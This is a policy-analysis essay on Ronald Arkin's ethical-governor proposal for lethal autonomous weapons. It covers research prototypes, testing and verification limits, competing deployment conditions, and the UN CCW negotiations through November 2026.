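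The remaining systems in Arkin's survey had little to do with combat. Shim, Arkin and Pettinati adapted the governor for patients with early-stage Parkinson's disease, who can lose control of their facial muscles and so be misread by caregivers. A small humanoid robot detects signs of trouble such as raised voices, applies rules from occupational therapy manuals, and steps in with a remark or a gesture. Arkin presents it as evidence that the design works in many fields. The robot shows that the architecture is flexible, but its mistakes are much easier to put right than a mistaken use of lethal force.

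The project nearest to military use was at the US Naval Postgraduate School, where Brutzman, Davis and colleagues wrote ethical constraints into the mission orders of unmanned undersea vehicles. An order can specify what the vehicle may and may not do, and when a human has to intervene. The researchers check the plan before the mission, and the software checks for violations during it. In a test on a search task, the vehicle kept out of forbidden areas and still completed its mission. Computers handle this kind of rule well because it requires only a map and the vehicle's position.

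Michael and Susan Anderson worked on a robot to care for elderly people. Ethicists judged a set of example cases, and a learning program used their answers to derive a principle for ranking actions by how well each satisfies duties such as minimising harm and respecting autonomy. According to Dennis and Fisher, the robot chose between six actions, including recharging itself, reminding a patient to take medicine and alerting an overseer. Arkin notes that the first tests were only in simulation. The method requires experts to agree about the cases, but armies and humanitarian lawyers often disagree about which strikes were proportionate.

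In Bristol, Vanderelst and Winfield gave a small humanoid robot an ethical layer that simulates the results of possible actions before the robot acts. The layer scores each action by how close it would bring people and the robot to danger and how far it would advance the robot's task, then picks the action with the highest total. They tested it on two robots, using a version of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The researchers later warned that someone could use such a layer to cause harm.

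An earlier Bristol experiment gives some idea of how such systems perform. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) describe it in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*. A robot the size of a coffee cup had to stop other robots, standing in for humans, from falling into a hole. When one "human" was in danger, the robot saved it every time. With two in danger, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. The ethical rule was the same in each case, and the robot often failed because it didn't have time to reach both.

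Dennis and her colleagues then rebuilt the task as a program on a grid of 25 squares and used formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program, as modelled, always satisfies a stated property. Their tool, a model checker, does this by checking every possible run. It proved that the robot always reached its goal, but it could not prove that the humans never fell into the hole, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person. It did prove that if the robot believed that a person was in danger and that it had a safe path to them, it would never come to believe that the person had fallen in. This proof is about the robot's beliefs, so it holds even if those beliefs are wrong.

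The Liverpool group's main work in this line concerned civilian unmanned aircraft. In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues built a prototype that chooses between emergency plans when every option breaks some rule, for example when fuel is low or another aircraft behaves erratically. They verified that it broke an ethical principle only when it had no better option. Armies would value that guarantee, but it depended on another program to supply the list of plans and the rules each would break. Most systems in the field depended on similar help. Dennis and Fisher found that the published case studies either used very simple methods to interpret a situation or had something else supply the answer.

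### Is the forecast holding up?

Izumi Nakamitsu's foreword to the UNODA volume seems to contradict Arkin, but they can both be right. She writes that "there is today no technical barrier to the deployment of LAWS", including weapons that could target humans or operate near civilians, and that the remaining barriers are arguably normative. She is describing weapons that work, which don't have to reliably obey the law as the ones Arkin describes do. A drone needs little more than a thermal camera and a warhead to attack anything warm and moving, but to attack only people it may lawfully attack, it needs everything that the governor's designers had to assume.

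This gap is a problem for Arkin's wider case. If armies can field autonomous weapons now but cannot make them comply with the law for another ten or twenty years, the first generations will be used in war without the software that made him hopeful. He wanted researchers to move "post-haste" for this reason, but armies don't have to wait for the researchers to finish.

Events since 2017 fit Nakamitsu's remark. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces in Libya had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones against retreating fighters the year before. It said the drones were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, but did not say whether any had killed someone without human direction. In Ukraine, drones have steered themselves over the last stretch after jamming cut the radio link, usually towards a target that a pilot had picked. Arkin correctly predicted that broken communications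 would push armies towards autonomy. But a drone that keeps following a chosen vehicle does not perform any of the legal checks he wanted to automate.

Research on those checks has moved more slowly. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) still ask which properties an ethical machine should have. They argue that asking the people affected for their values is not enough to guarantee correct behaviour, since some dilemmas have no agreed solution. A model checker is useful only once someone has decided what to prove. In military work, *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) calls proportionality a crucial principle for software that advises on threats, and says that weighing a threat against the risks of a countermeasure will usually involve some form of human control. Such software helps a person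 make the judgement, which is a more modest aim than Arkin's.

The biggest change since 2017 is that AI has become more capable in general. Arkin's team had to write each rule as a logical formula. A language model can apply a rule written in ordinary words to a picture or description of a scene and explain its answer, which eases the problem of abstract and imprecise rules. But its behaviour is learned, which makes it much harder to verify than the Liverpool group's programs, which could be verified only because their rules were explicit. Better reasoning also can't determine whether a man on a roof is a sniper or a roofer if the drone's camera doesn't show the difference.

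The early end of Arkin's range therefore looks too soon for the hardest cases, while the range as a whole may be too late for the easiest. Against warships at sea or tanks in an empty desert, where there are few civilians to mistake for a target, a weapon might meet his standard by 2027 without much ethical software. In a town, 2027 looks much too soon. AI is improving fast enough that 2037 is possible, but showing that a weapon met the standard there would require testing its perception and legal checks together against people trying to fool it, and none of the prototypes in his survey went through trials like that.

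## What testing and conditions on deployment did Arkin ask for?

Arkin makes few explicit demands in his chapter of the UNODA collection. He calls formal verification "crucial" for ensuring ethical behaviour, and describes a governor that blocks any attack a human commander has not ordered. He wants researchers to work faster towards "safe and ethical deployment", and he endorses a standards project at the IEEE, the engineers' professional body. He does not list conditions that a weapon must meet before an army uses it, and he takes no position on a ban or a moratorium.

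### The conditions in Arkin's earlier papers

Arkin said more on this subject in his 2013 essay, *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*. He shortened it for a Red Cross expert meeting in March 2014, and the short version appears in the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2014). In both versions, Arkin gives the same six reasons for optimism as in the 2017 chapter, but he attaches conditions to them.

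Arkin supported a moratorium on deployment until the technology met international standards, but he did not specify the standards or who would judge whether a weapon met them. He was following an April 2013 report by Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions. Heyns had asked states to stop testing, producing, transferring, acquiring, deploying and using lethal autonomous weapons until they agreed on an international framework. Arkin's version was weaker because he wanted research to continue. It would also end once the weapons met the standards, whereas Heyns's would last until governments decided what to do about them, and that decision might be a ban.

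Arkin's baseline was that robots should obey international humanitarian law better than humans do, "without mission performance erosion". The condition on mission performance matters because a robot that never fired would never break the law. He thought robots could reach this standard under "bounded morality", his term for moral competence needed only in narrow, highly specific situations. He had wars between states in mind and did not expect such robots to be ready soon for counterinsurgency, where fighters live among civilians.

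Arkin also wanted robots to supplement soldiers, and he wanted armies to introduce them gradually instead of through "haphazard deployments". He thought a human must always bear responsibility for the use of these robots. He was willing to hold scientists, industrialists and policymakers to account for violations, as well as commanders and soldiers.

These conditions are sensible but too vague to stop anyone from deploying a weapon. An army could describe almost any new weapon as an adjunct that it was introducing gradually for a narrow purpose. The baseline is the only condition a weapon could clearly fail, and Arkin did not explain how to measure it.

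### His case against a ban

Arkin wanted the research done before any ban, and argued that if robots proved better than soldiers at protecting civilians, there might be a moral duty to use them. He compared this with Human Rights Watch's view that armies attacking cities have a moral duty to use precision-guided weapons, and thought the organisation was contradicting itself by demanding a ban before the research was done. The comparison is imperfect because precision guidance helps a bomb hit a target that a human has chosen, whereas an autonomous weapon also chooses the target.

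Arkin argued that existing law is enough, at least at first glance. Armies may not use a weapon until they can show it is capable of adequate distinction and proportionality, so a robot that cannot meet those rules is already unlawful. He thought states should add new law only when someone has shown that the existing law is inadequate. His position is reasonable, but it leaves each state to judge its own weapons, usually in reviews that other states never see.

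He also doubted that anyone could enforce a ban. Weapons such as Patriot were already in service ("The horse is out of the barn"), and he recalled that Pope Innocent II had banned the crossbow in 1139, to little effect. A moratorium has the same problem, since a government willing to break a ban secretly would do the same with a moratorium. But governments would give up less under a moratorium, so more of them might join. Arkin told campaigners they would do better to call for one, though he found even a moratorium hard to imagine. He would not oppose a ban if international society wanted it.

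### The 2019 roadmap

In October 2019 Arkin co-wrote a more concrete proposal, "A Path Towards Reasonable Autonomous Weapons Regulation", in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. Its seven authors disagreed about a ban. They included Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh, AI researchers who had campaigned for one, and Paul Scharre, who wrote the security chapter in the UNODA volume.

They proposed a five-year, renewable moratorium on developing, deploying, transferring and using lethal autonomous weapons that target people. They exempted weapons aimed at vehicles and equipment, non-lethal weapons, and research on reducing harm to civilians. They also exempted weapons that hunt specific individuals whom a human has already chosen, within a limited area and time. Besides the moratorium, they wanted states to agree on principles for human involvement, prevent accidental escalation, and keep the weapons away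 from criminals and terrorists.

The roadmap replaced Arkin's "narrow situations" with a distinction between attacking people and attacking objects, which diplomats could write into a treaty. It would have held back the weapons for which his humanitarian claim matters most, while letting researchers keep trying to prove that claim.

### Davison's conditions

Neil Davison's chapter in the UNODA volume is far more specific than Arkin's. He starts with the legal review that a state must carry out before adopting a new weapon. Reviewers need a very high level of confidence in an autonomous weapon because the commander has to judge whether an attack is lawful earlier than usual, before the weapon has found its target. Davison wants proof that the weapon is predictable, meaning its users know how it will function in given circumstances, and reliable, meaning it functions that way consistently.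 Engineers must verify both for "all foreseeable scenarios of use", with tests in realistic environments.

Davison says commanders then have to limit the weapon's task, type of target, munition, environment, how far it can move and how long it operates. If these limits do not ensure compliance with IHL, a human must supervise the weapon over a two-way link and be able to change its instructions or cancel the attack. Davison adds that a state is responsible if it uses a weapon that it has not adequately tested, and that a commander who knowingly launches one whose effects he cannot reasonably predict may face criminal charges.

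Marco Sassòli, a law professor at the University of Geneva, took a position between Arkin's and Davison's at the 2014 ICRC meeting. He accepted the average soldier as the standard, but wanted the robot compared with that standard for each attack, so that it would hand any attack it could not carry out properly back to a human. He thought a robot might one day estimate the danger to civilians. Military advantage would be harder to estimate, because it changes constantly with the commander's plans and someone would have to keep the robot informed. His limits on use were much clearer than Arkin's "narrow situations". For the time being, he advised armies to use such weapons only against declared enemy forces in high-intensity fighting, where no proportionality judgement is needed, and only once the weapons could recognise surrender.

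### Two weapons compared

Arkin's and Davison's conditions lead to similar conclusions about some weapons and very different ones about others. Davison gives the example of an "active protection" system, which detects a rocket flying at a vehicle and destroys it before it hits. A weapon that searches a wide area for people to attack, without supervision, is at the other extreme.

| Condition | Vehicle's anti-rocket defence | Wide-area search for people |
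|---|---|---|
| Arkin: better than soldiers | Soldiers are too slow to do the job at all | Nobody has the data to tell |
| Arkin: narrow situation | Met | Met only where there are almost no civilians |
| Arkin: adjunct to soldiers | Met, since it protects the crew | Doubtful if it operates far from any soldier |
| Davison: limits on task, target, place and duration | Easy to set | Not met unless the area and time shrink |
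| Davison: supervision | The crew can switch it off, but may not have time to cancel a shot | Possible only while the radio link works |

The anti-rocket system passes nearly every test. The remaining danger is to people standing near the vehicle, including friendly infantry, so the crew needs rules about when to switch it on.

Arkin and Davison would disagree about the search weapon. If trials proved that it killed fewer civilians than infantry would, Arkin's baseline would favour using it, and he might consider its use a duty. Davison would still object that the commander doesn't know where or when it will attack, and so cannot judge proportionality or call off a strike when circumstances change. The army could satisfy him by shrinking the search area or keeping a radio link, but a smaller area makes the weapon less useful, and enemies can jam the link.

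If such evidence existed, Davison's insistence on human judgement might lead to more civilian deaths. Without such evidence, his limits are the better protection, because an army can check whether a weapon has a time limit but cannot yet check whether it is more humane than a platoon.

### What testing would take

As an illustration, suppose testers stage a series of encounters in which a weapon has to decide whether to fire, and it makes no mistakes. If its true error rate is $p$, the chance of getting through $n$ independent encounters without an error is $(1-p)^n$. To be 95% confident that the rate is below $p$, the testers need enough encounters to bring that chance down to 5%:

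$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1 in 100 takes 299 error-free trials. Showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995. A single error raises the number of trials needed, to 473 in the first case.

A few thousand trials are feasible, especially in simulation, but every trial has to resemble real use, which is difficult to achieve. Trials in an empty field reveal little about how a weapon would perform in a market, so testers would need a separate series for each setting in which they wanted this level of confidence. Real enemies will hide, dress as civilians and try to deceive the sensors once they learn how the weapon works. A major software update may make the old results worthless. For simulated trials, it may also be unclear whether the simulator is realistic.

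Testing whether robots are "better than soldiers" also requires an error rate for soldiers, and nobody knows how often soldiers wrongly fire in comparable encounters. Testers could put soldiers through the same exercises, but soldiers who know that nobody can die will not feel the fear and anger on which Arkin's argument depends. Testers would also have to count the lawful targets that the robots and soldiers missed, because otherwise an overcautious robot would score best.

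The ICRC noted in 2014 that there were no standard methods for testing autonomous systems. At its meeting, Noel Sharkey argued that testing for unanticipated circumstances is not viable. Strictly speaking, he is right, because testers cannot stage a situation nobody has thought of. Darren Ansell, of the University of Central Lancashire, also pointed out that safety-critical aircraft software always gives the same output for the same input, whereas many of the best methods for recognising objects and planning are unpredictable. At the time, regulators had no way to certify such unpredictable software for releasing weapons.

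### What formal verification adds

Formal verification can fill some of these gaps. A proof covers every case in the model rather than a sample, including combinations that no tester would think to try. Engineers could prove, for example, that a governor never releases a weapon without a commander's order, or after its time limit has expired. Instead of running thousands of trials to check those rules, they could then use the trials to test the weapon's perception.

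But a proof about a robot's beliefs, like the Liverpool group's, holds even when the beliefs are wrong. Engineers also cannot prove that the beliefs are right, because recognition software learns from examples what civilians look like, and no one has a mathematical definition of a civilian that a proof could use. They can prove more limited things, for instance that small changes to a particular image will not change the label the software gives it.

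Verification suits Davison's conditions better than Arkin's baseline, because limits on place, time and permission to fire are easy to express as logical properties, but "more humane than a soldier" is not. Proofs that a weapon obeys those limits still depend on working instruments. A weapon that receives false satellite signals may calculate that it is inside its boundary and attack when it is outside.

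### What governments have adopted

The United States issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in November 2012. Arkin called it close to a "quasi-moratorium" because it restricted certain classes of lethal robot. The 2023 version requires realistic testing and requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles against incoming attacks are exempt. These requirements resemble Davison's development stage, and the two approvals partly provide for the gradual introduction Arkin wanted. But the directive does not require a weapon to outperform soldiers, and the Pentagon can waive the approvals or rewrite the policy. President Trump ordered an update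 in June 2026, which the Pentagon had not released by late September, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026).

In 2019 the members of the CCW at the UN adopted eleven guiding principles, including that humans remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons, as Arkin and Davison had both insisted. In 2021 the ICRC proposed a treaty that would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those aimed at people, and limit the targets, duration, area and scale of the rest. It would have put much of Davison's chapter into law, but at the CCW's review conference that December, members could not agree to negotiate a treaty.

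In 2023 the members told the GGE to draft "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether it would be binding. The Dutch chair developed a "rolling text", and in September 2025, 42 states called it a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 states said so, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

The United States and Russia weakened that text at the group's last session, in September 2026. Their diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising it behind closed doors on the final day, according to IANS's summary of a Washington Post investigation. They removed the requirement that weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner, two qualities that Davison's legal review depends on. They also deleted a duty to consider ethics and a requirement that humans review targets identified by AI before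 an attack. Human Rights Watch found that the final report no longer mentioned design and development, when testing happens, or the ability to explain and trace a system's decisions. The report still states that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement, and it restricts systems that cannot operate within the law.

谭 (2026) points out in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a report for China's Xinhua news agency, that some of the deleted safeguards resembled the Pentagon's own rules. The American objection was therefore not simply that such safeguards are unworkable. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a blog post summarising the Guardian's reporting, explains that Washington largely prefers to let each state set its own controls in line with IHL.

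### The November 2026 conference

The next review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Bot Mutiny reports that in October, 50 states, including France, Germany and Brazil, had asked for 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. Halfway through the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding treaty, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026).

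*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the bargaining. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so his judgements are partisan. The majority first proposed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, but by Friday night it had retreated to "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning the text still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", to which Russia reportedly objected, but both phrases were gone by half past three.

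ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the conference agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", though she acknowledged that it might be seen as falling short. Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted treaty negotiations to begin by the end of 2026. Treaty supporters argue that the weapons will soon be too widely used to regulate easily, while ABC News describes Russia and the United States as wanting fewer limits on developing them.

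Both sides can find support in Arkin's writings. The states that resisted can cite his view that existing law is probably enough, but in 2013 and again in 2019 he also wanted armies to hold weapons back, which those states have not agreed to do. Løvold now wants supporters to pursue a treaty outside the CCW, where no single country could veto it. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines came about that way. Arkin notes in his chapter in the UNODA volume that China, Russia, the United States and 34 other countries never joined it, and a treaty on autonomous weapons would probably also begin without several of their main producers.
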